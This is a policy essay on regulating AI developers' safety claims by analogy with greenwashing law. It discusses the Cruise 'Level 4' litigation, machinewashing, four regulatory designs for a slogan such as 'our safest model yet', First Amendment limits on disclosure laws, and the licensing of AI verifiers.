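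OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. It attributes this to the unplanned complexity that comes with each new level of capability. Aircraft makers can learn from decades of crashes and known causes of failure, but a frontier developer may be making a safety case for an ability that no model had six months ago.

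Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. In his view, auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while under heavy pressure to let development continue. He expects this to result in safety-washing, in which companies carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

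Westover's criticism of using safety cases to decide whether development may continue is strong. If nobody can make a convincing case, a regulator must either stop the company or accept a poor case. Advertising law avoids this choice, because a company without a convincing case can release the model and leave out the claim. His warning about the stamp still applies to advertising, since "backed by a safety case" is an establishment claim and would mislead customers who assume the case is as good as one for an aircraft.

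### "Level 4" and "fully driverless"

"Safe" is a difficult word partly because it has no agreed definition. *Shamoon v. GM* shows how much difference a definition can make. Investors sued General Motors and its self-driving car subsidiary, Cruise, after a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023 and dragged her about 20 feet. They alleged that the companies had exaggerated what the cars could do. In March 2025 a federal court in Michigan decided which of the investors' claims could proceed, assuming for that purpose that the facts they alleged were true.

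Executives had described the cars as having "Level 4" autonomy, a term defined by the engineering body SAE. A Level 4 system must do all the driving in the conditions it was designed for. If it cannot continue a trip reliably, it must bring the car to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The investors alleged that the cars often stalled in traffic and blocked emergency vehicles, and that remote staff took over driving tasks 2–4% of the time. The court compared these claims with the SAE definition and held that the investors had plausibly alleged that the cars were not Level 4, according to the opinion in *In re: General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, available on FindLaw.

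"Fully driverless" had no such definition, so the court looked at how the companies had used it. They had repeatedly explained that it meant nobody sat in the car ready to take over, and Cruise had disclosed that remote staff assisted the cars. The investors alleged that Cruise employed 1.5 workers per vehicle, who intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. The court dismissed the claim because this allegation, even if true, did not contradict that meaning. But it let the investors challenge one executive's statement that the cars operated with "the human out of the loop", because that suggested no people were involved.

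The investors also lost over the claim that the cars were "safer than a human driver". They described the cars' erratic driving in detail but gave no comparable figures for human drivers. People also drive erratically, and the court would not guess whether the cars were worse. The reasonable-basis rule would have required Cruise to have those figures before it made the comparison, whereas the securities rule required the investors to supply them after the crash.

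Pao and colleagues, who advise companies, conclude from the case that because the AI industry has no standard definitions, a company is safer using plain, non-technical language, which a court is less likely to measure against a standard. They also recommend documenting the basis for every AI claim before making it. The advice about language may be sound for avoiding a fraud suit, but companies that follow it benefit from telling investors less. It would be poor advice for advertising under the FTC's rule, because a company needs evidence for every reasonable meaning of a vague word.

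Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors’ Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the judge dismissed GM and its executives from the case because a former Cruise chief had made the statements still at issue. By June the investors were seeking permission to sue as a class, according to Law360's *Shamoon,et al v. General Motors Company et al*. The 2025 ruling shows that "Level 4" was specific enough to test, but it does not show that Cruise's cars failed that test.

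AI developers have some defined terms, though they mostly write the definitions themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A statement that a model is below the Critical threshold for cybersecurity would be much easier to check than "low-risk". The framework's rule for releasing a High-capability model is vaguer, since it requires only that OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. OpenAI can also change its own terms, whereas GM could not have rewritten the SAE's definition of Level 4. OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

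### When a new version needs new evidence

Evidence about one version supports a claim about the next only if nothing relevant has changed. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's framework for complying with Californian and EU law requires updates when a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise its risk, and a formal review at least once a year. These triggers are sensible, but a developer often has to test a model to find out whether its capabilities have changed. The table suggests how different changes affect older evidence.

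| Change | Evidence that may no longer hold | What the developer should test |
|---|---|---|
| More training | Every measured failure rate | The full set of safety tests, including conversations the model has not seen |
| A looser filter | Results obtained with the old filter | The model and the new filter together |
| A new tool, such as web access or payments | Results from conversation alone | What the model does as well as what it writes |
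| A new group of users, such as teenagers | Results from adults | Conversations typical of the new group |
| A newly published attack on an unchanged model | Earlier results on resistance to attack | The new attack and variations on it |

Evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability goes out of date particularly fast. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could have argued that earlier models were not capable enough to do this. For Astra, it has to show that its safeguards work, which it cannot do with tests of a weaker model's knowledge.

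A quick check of the new version may be much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the old version had no failures in 10,000 representative conversations and the new one has none in 300. The developer can report no failures for both, but the upper bound on the failure rate has risen from 0.03% to 1%. At 100 million conversations a day, that means up to a million daily failures instead of 30,000. The developer could repeat all 10,000 conversations, provided it had not used them to train the new version.

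A developer can avoid some of this work by naming the version and date in its claim. "Version 4 passed these tests in March" remains true after version 5 appears. But it could still mislead people if the developer left it on the sign-up page for version 5.

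## Which features of green-claims law could govern AI safety claims

A developer that states which version it tested and when is already doing what green-claims law tries to make companies do. Regulators could require the same of other developers by enforcing the reasonable-basis rule after a claim appears, publishing an official guide to safety terms, banning generic claims and uncertified labels, or making companies get each claim verified before using it. All four have a history in environmental marketing.

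### From greenwashing to machinewashing

Seele and Schultz (2022), in *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing*, define machinewashing as a strategy of misleading people about ethical AI through words, pictures, omissions or the AI itself. Their examples of claims with no specific meaning include the environmental terms "eco-friendly" and "non-toxic" and the AI terms "ethical AI", "fair AI" and "trustworthy AI". They also warn that, without proper control, the AI certification schemes several groups were then developing could mislead people, as eco-labels had.

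Machinewashing was expected to be harder to police than greenwashing for three reasons. AI had few dedicated watchdogs in 2022, a biased algorithm attracts less attention than an oil spill, and companies can change their software after making a claim about it. The first problem is less serious now that the FTC and many state attorneys general are investigating developers, but the other two remain.

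Their definition of machinewashing would not work well as a legal rule, because a "strategy" suggests intent. A developer that sincerely believed an untested claim would not be machinewashing, but it would still lack a reasonable basis for the claim. The definition also covers lobbying against regulation, which advertising law does not regulate.

More recent work on "AI washing" is mostly about exaggerated abilities. Elsayed compares the unexplained use of "machine learning" with the unexplained use of "green", and an "autonomous" service that relies on human staff with a hybrid car sold as "zero-emissions". Other researchers have studied what companies tell investors. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Washing* describes a study in which Ilan Strauss and colleagues examined more than 7,800 corporate filings and found that roughly two-thirds of AI disclosures emphasised benefits but omitted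 significant risks. These omissions resemble the hidden trade-offs TerraChoice found on packaging, although a vague filing is not a false claim about a product.

These papers show convincingly that companies mislead people about AI in familiar ways. Whether the same legal remedies would work is a separate question. The remedies differ considerably, as a single advertising slogan can show.

### "Our safest model yet" under four designs

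Suppose a developer advertises a new chatbot as "our safest model yet". Its previous model helped with one in 1,000 dangerous requests, and the new one helps with one in 2,000. But the new model is also more capable, so half of its harmful answers would work in practice, compared with 5% of the old model's. Out of a million dangerous requests, the old model would give 50 usable answers and the new one would give 250, five times as many, even though it helps half as often.

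| Design | What happens to the slogan | Who pays | Institution it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable-basis rule, enforced after publication | Lawful if the developer already has evidence for every reasonable meaning | The developer for tests, taxpayers for investigations, and anyone harmed before the enforcer acts | An enforcer whose staff can judge AI tests and who can fine a first offence |
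| Official guide to safety terms | The guide advises naming the earlier model, the danger and the test | Taxpayers for consumer research, developers for rewording | A body that surveys users and updates the guide often |
| Ban on generic claims and uncertified labels | Unlawful without specifics beside it, unless the model meets a recognised standard | Developers whose models deserve the slogan but who may not use it alone | A public standard for safety, and independent monitors for labels |
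| Prior verification | The developer cannot publish it until a verifier approves | Developers in fees and delay, and probably their customers | Accredited verifiers with access to both models |

Under the reasonable-basis rule, the developer could argue that the slogan is puffery, like "our best phone ever". The FTC would have a good answer, since tests can compare two models and customers care about safety. The two sides would then argue about what readers understood. If a significant minority thought the slogan referred to overall danger, a developer that had measured only refusals would lose. This design needs no new statute, but the launch campaign would probably end before the FTC finished its investigation.

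A guide could settle the argument about puffery in advance. Under the Green Guides, companies should already consider whether an environmental improvement causes harm elsewhere, and a guide for AI could apply the same principle to dangers that grow with a model's abilities. The developer might then write: "In our March tests, this model helped with half as many dangerous requests as version 4, but its answers were more often usable." Few marketing departments would publish the second half of that sentence, and many would drop the slogan instead. That would be reasonable, because the slogan alone misleads customers.

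The FTC did not update its 1998 Green Guides until 2012, and a 14-year gap would be far too long for AI. A guide would last longer if it explained how consumers understand words such as "safe" and "tested" and let developers choose the tests, because tests change faster than the public's understanding of a word.

The ban is the easiest design to enforce, since an official could object to the slogan after reading only the advertisement. The EU's ban on generic claims would not apply to this slogan because it covers only environmental claims. But the EU's rule on sustainability labels also covers social qualities, so it might apply to an "ethical AI" badge, depending on how courts interpret "social".

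The result of prior verification would depend on whether the verifier counted refusals or usable answers. Unless the law specified which to count, developers could look for a verifier who preferred the more flattering measure. Delay would also be a problem. If verification took six weeks and the developer updated its model every four, each certificate would describe a model that customers no longer used.

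A guide, enforced through the reasonable-basis rule, is probably the best of the four for a slogan this ambiguous. Together they would push the developer to say which danger it had reduced, without requiring an official to decide which model was safer.

### When experts disagree about the test

The most serious objection to borrowing from green-claims law is that scientists can often measure environmental effects, whereas experts disagree about what makes an AI model safe. A laboratory can weigh the recycled plastic in a bottle, for example, but there is no comparable test for how likely a model is to help cause an epidemic.

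Regulators of green claims have often faced terms that nobody could measure properly, and they have handled them in several ways. The FTC declined to define "sustainable". The EU decided that meeting an environmental standard was not enough by itself to justify the word. In *ECM BioFilms*, the FTC let the company report only what the available test had measured. Canada required an "internationally recognized methodology" whether or not one existed, and soon repealed the requirement.

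Of these approaches, only Canada's depended on an agreed method, and it was the only one that failed. The treatment of ECM would suit AI better. A developer could report that its model refused 98% of a fixed set of dangerous requests, even if experts disagreed about what that meant for public safety, but it could not call the model "safe" without qualification on that basis. The law can therefore still apply when the science is uncertain, though the uncertainty limits what the developer may claim.

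The same uncertainty can also serve as a reason to delay regulation. Yew and Judge cite research by Casper and colleagues on how demands for "evidence-based" AI policy can postpone rules, as similar demands did for tobacco and climate change. Under a substantiation rule, the argument that the evidence is too uncertain to regulate would also count against a developer's own broad safety claims.

The objection is much stronger against official safety labels and against verifying broad claims. An authority that certified a model as "safe" would have to decide which dangers counted and how much risk was acceptable. It would also have to decide how many harmless questions a model could refuse, since a model that refused everything would do very well on a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests.

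Carbon offsets are the closest environmental parallel. Judging whether an offset cut emissions requires estimating what would have happened without the payment, which nobody can observe. A claim that a safeguard prevented an attack likewise depends on an estimate of what the attacker would otherwise have done. The FTC declined to define this property of offsets, known as additionality, and regulators should expect at least as much trouble with a label that promised a low risk of catastrophe.

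### Bystanders, secrets and updates

A person killed in an attack planned with a chatbot may never have used it or seen its advertising. Greenwashing cases can also involve harm to bystanders, as when fumes from Volkswagen's diesels harmed people who had never bought one. In both cases, refunds go to buyers, and advertising law protects bystanders only indirectly, by stopping companies from winning customers with false claims.

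That protection depends on buyers caring about harm to strangers. People who pay extra for a "clean" car usually do care, but someone who wants help with emails may not ask whether the same chatbot could help a terrorist. The FTC presumes that safety claims are material, but a developer could try to rebut that presumption by showing that its customers ignored the claim about terrorism. Consumer law could therefore be weakest against false claims about the worst dangers. California's SB 53 is a better model for those claims, because the state does not have to prove that any customer saw or cared about them.

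Some evidence for AI safety claims, such as a model's answers to weapons questions, would be dangerous to publish, unlike a shampoo maker's invoices for recycled plastic. The US reasonable-basis rule suits such evidence because companies give their evidence to the FTC privately. The EU's proposed directive would have made companies publish their studies except for trade secrets, so an AI version would need a wider exception.

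Secrecy also makes abuse easier, since a developer could call an embarrassing result too dangerous to release. Someone outside the company should see everything and decide what to withhold. A law passed in Illinois is a useful model. According to DLA Piper (2026), it gives auditors access to all necessary materials and requires them to follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. Rival companies would still be unable to check the withheld evidence.

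Frequent updates cause more trouble for certificates than for substantiation, because a certifier has to test every version or certify the developer's testing process. Certifying the process is more practical, but customers could easily mistake a "certified process" for a certified model. Seele and Schultz point out that a company can use an update to change what a system does without telling anyone. A certificate should therefore lapse when the developer adds a tool or removes a filter, even if the product keeps its name.

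### System cards and commercial speech

Developers make many of their safety statements in system cards and research papers, which do not look much like advertisements. Whether courts treat these statements as advertising matters in the United States because the First Amendment protects commercial speech less than other speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that courts look for speech connected with proposing a sale, and often ask whether the speech promotes a product or has an economic motive.

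A system card that a developer links from its sales page could well count as a marketing claim, since business customers use it to choose a model. A paper on a new testing method, with no product attached, probably would not. If the developer later quoted the paper in an advertisement, the quotation would be a marketing claim. This is a sensible place to draw the line, because if regulators demanded the same proof for every sentence in a system card as for an advertisement, company lawyers would remove the tentative findings that make the document useful to other researchers.

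The same distinction affects laws that make developers publish information. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, courts use three tests for such laws. Strict scrutiny is the default when the government dictates what someone must say, and laws rarely survive it. The *Central Hudson* test, which the court applied in *POM Wonderful*, covers commercial speech and is less strict. Under the *Zauderer* test, which is the easiest to pass, the government can require purely factual, uncontroversial information about a product if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

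The lawsuit over California's AB 2013 is an early case on how these tests apply to AI. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains personal information. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued as the law took effect at the start of 2026 and asked for a preliminary injunction to block it during the case.

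On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal court in Los Angeles refused. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. A customer might want to know, for example, whether a developer had used certain medical data. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use such information.

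The ruling was a narrower victory for California than that headline suggests, because Bernal decided only that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to succeed. He was inclined to think the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, since evidence might show that the summaries did little to help consumers or that the law required more than necessary.

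xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In its brief, it argued that the only interest California had asserted was "consumer curiosity", which is not enough, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California replied that facts that help customers choose a model are "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. The Knight Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, supported a relaxed test for accurate information about commercial products in its brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). xAI asked the appeal judges on 18 November to reverse Bernal's decision, and they had published no ruling by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

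Other Ninth Circuit decisions suggest that a law on safety disclosures could be harder to defend in court than one on training data. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit reversed a lower court's refusal to block a California law requiring social media companies to report how they moderate content. It applied strict scrutiny because the reports covered subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. In another case, it blocked a law requiring online services to report on risks to children, reasoning that the law made businesses give opinions about harmful content.

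Courts can also strike down a required warning when scientists disagree about the risk. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts did this with cancer warnings for acrylamide and glyphosate but upheld a notice about radiation from mobile phones. A compulsory label saying that a model "may contribute to a catastrophe" would be open to the same challenge. A rule requiring developers to publish the number of test conversations and failures would be easier to defend.

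Sokhansanj and Arnold therefore advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments and to tie the disclosures to products that people use. This advice is hard to follow in safety law, where the judgment is often the most important part. Readers of a system card want to know whether the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, and why. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, so it may be more vulnerable to a legal challenge than AB 2013.

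Environmental disclosure laws face similar uncertainty. According to King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California's SB 253 and SB 261* (2026), the Ninth Circuit blocked California's climate-related financial risk law in November 2025 while it considered an appeal, but let the state's corporate climate data law go ahead. At the January 2026 hearing, the two sides debated whether the required disclosures were purely factual and uncontroversial.

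A substantiation rule is easier to defend under the First Amendment because it applies only when a company chooses to make a claim. Courts also developed the more lenient *Zauderer* test for disclosures such as a required explanation beside a misleading "safe", whereas a ban on the word or a prior-approval requirement would probably have to satisfy the stricter *Central Hudson* test. The EU's ban on generic claims would therefore be much harder to copy in the United States than the Green Guides' advice to qualify them.

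### Licensing the people who check

American legislators have recently focused on who should check AI developers. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (October 2025) described a campaign by Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, for state laws under which independent panels would test models and applications. Testing would be voluntary, and companies that proved they met safety standards would gain some immunity from later lawsuits over harm. That immunity would give developers a strong reason to take part, but it could leave victims worse off if the panels were lenient.

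On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, a Fathom-backed law on independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to a summary from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, the SB 813 framework is voluntary, and the verification organisations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. Working groups will help identify safety standards. The state must certify verification organisations by January 2028, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

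According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the state must open the register by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered people may carry out the audits the law covers. Those audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both bills because California would have its own rules while national and international standards were still developing. Canada's experience suggests this concern is fair, although SB 813 provides for work on standards and does not require anyone to seek verification.

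Illinois went further by making audits compulsory. In July 2026, DLA Piper described the state's statute as the only US AI law requiring third-party audits. By then, members of Congress from both parties had released a discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license verification organisations and large frontier developers would hire them. Virginia had ordered a study of whether such a system was feasible.

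Bills in other states differ in what the verifier would check. A New York bill would have the state accredit people to verify that frontier developers follow their own safety frameworks, with regulations due by 1 July 2028. An Ohio bill would have the attorney general license organisations to assess models against best practices for preventing injury and property damage. A similar Minnesota bill would have a state commissioner license them. Ohio's approach is closer to a product test, whereas a developer could pass New York's check by following a weak framework.

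California's new laws govern how developers and models are checked, so a guide to the word "safe" in advertisements is still needed. The laws may make such a guide more necessary. Once California certifies verification organisations, a developer could put "independently verified" on its sign-up page after an audit of its internal controls, and many customers would think the model itself had passed a safety test. The Green Guides' rule on seals would suit this case well, since companies following it must state clearly what the certifier assessed.

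Legislators must also decide who pays for the checking. The Next Web reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. METR did the work with a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. An evaluator that cannot afford such an inquiry without the developer's help is not fully independent, though accepting the free access does not show that METR's findings were biased. A levy on all large developers, paid into a fund they did not control, would give evaluators the same resources without making them ask the company under investigation.
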